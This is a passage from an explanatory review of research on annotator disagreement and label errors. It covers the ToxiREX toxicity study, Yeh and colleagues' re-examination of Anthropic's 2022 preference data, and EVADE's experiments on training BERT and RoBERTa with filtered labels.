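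*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a later study, sorted disagreements more finely. Three raters described what toxic Reddit comments implied, then corrected their mistakes and classified their disagreements. Before corrections, they gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% for every question. For example, one rater focused on a comment's suggestion that an earthquake had harmed Muslim Turks, while another focused on its criticism of President Erdoğan, and both descriptions were correct. In most of the remaining disagreements, the raters accepted one another's interpretations as valid.

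This analysis covered only 47 of 499 English comments, all chosen because the raters had agreed on four basic questions. The raters may also have been generous when classifying their own disagreements. Even so, the corrections show that the form of a question can cause raters to disagree when none of them has made a mistake or holds a different opinion.

### Whether filtered data train better models

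In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined the chatbot comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. They compared the human choices with those of eight highly rated reward models. All eight models disagreed with the original rater in 7% of cases, and at most three agreed with the rater in another 19%. Three new raters then judged 160 of the comparisons and explained their answers.

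The original choice was a clear mistake in 64% of the cases where all eight models and most of the new raters disagreed with it. In one, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original rater preferred an answer that suggested board games. Where the new raters disagreed among themselves, only 2% of the cases were mistakes, while 94% came from subjective requests, different ideas of what mattered, or different thresholds for a good answer. The sample was small, but it suggests that disagreement among raters is a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

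Yeh and colleagues used these findings to design an automatic cleaning method. GPT-4 rated a chatbot trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data in 77% of comparisons. This suggests that cleaning can help, but the figure includes ties, and GPT-4 may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward models. The result doesn't show whether people whose choices the cleaning changed would also prefer the new chatbot.

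*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) measured success differently, by training two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on versions of the VariErr labels and testing them on 550 other items, each labelled by 100 crowd workers. A higher F1 score means a model is better at picking the right label, and a lower distance score means its predicted split of opinion is closer to the crowd's.

| Labels used for training | BERT: F1 | BERT: distance | RoBERTa: F1 | RoBERTa: distance |
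|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.584 | 0.170 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Without errors the raters identified | 0.550 | 0.251 | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Without errors that AI models identified (12 versions) | 0.586–0.642 | 0.170–0.246 | 0.629–0.676 | 0.159–0.279 |

Removing errors that raters found in their own work made both models worse on both measures. Removing errors that AI models found improved every F1 score but moved the predicted split of opinion further from the crowd's in 23 of 24 comparisons.

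A likely reason is that deleting labels makes the remaining ones look more certain. In the newspaper example, only one label is left after the raters' own checks, so the model learns to predict that everyone would choose it. If a quarter of the crowd chooses something else, that prediction will be too confident. Some of those crowd answers may be careless, so a model that matches the crowd may not match considered opinion. But a requester who wants to know how opinion divides should not judge a filter only by whether the trained model picks the most popular answer more often.
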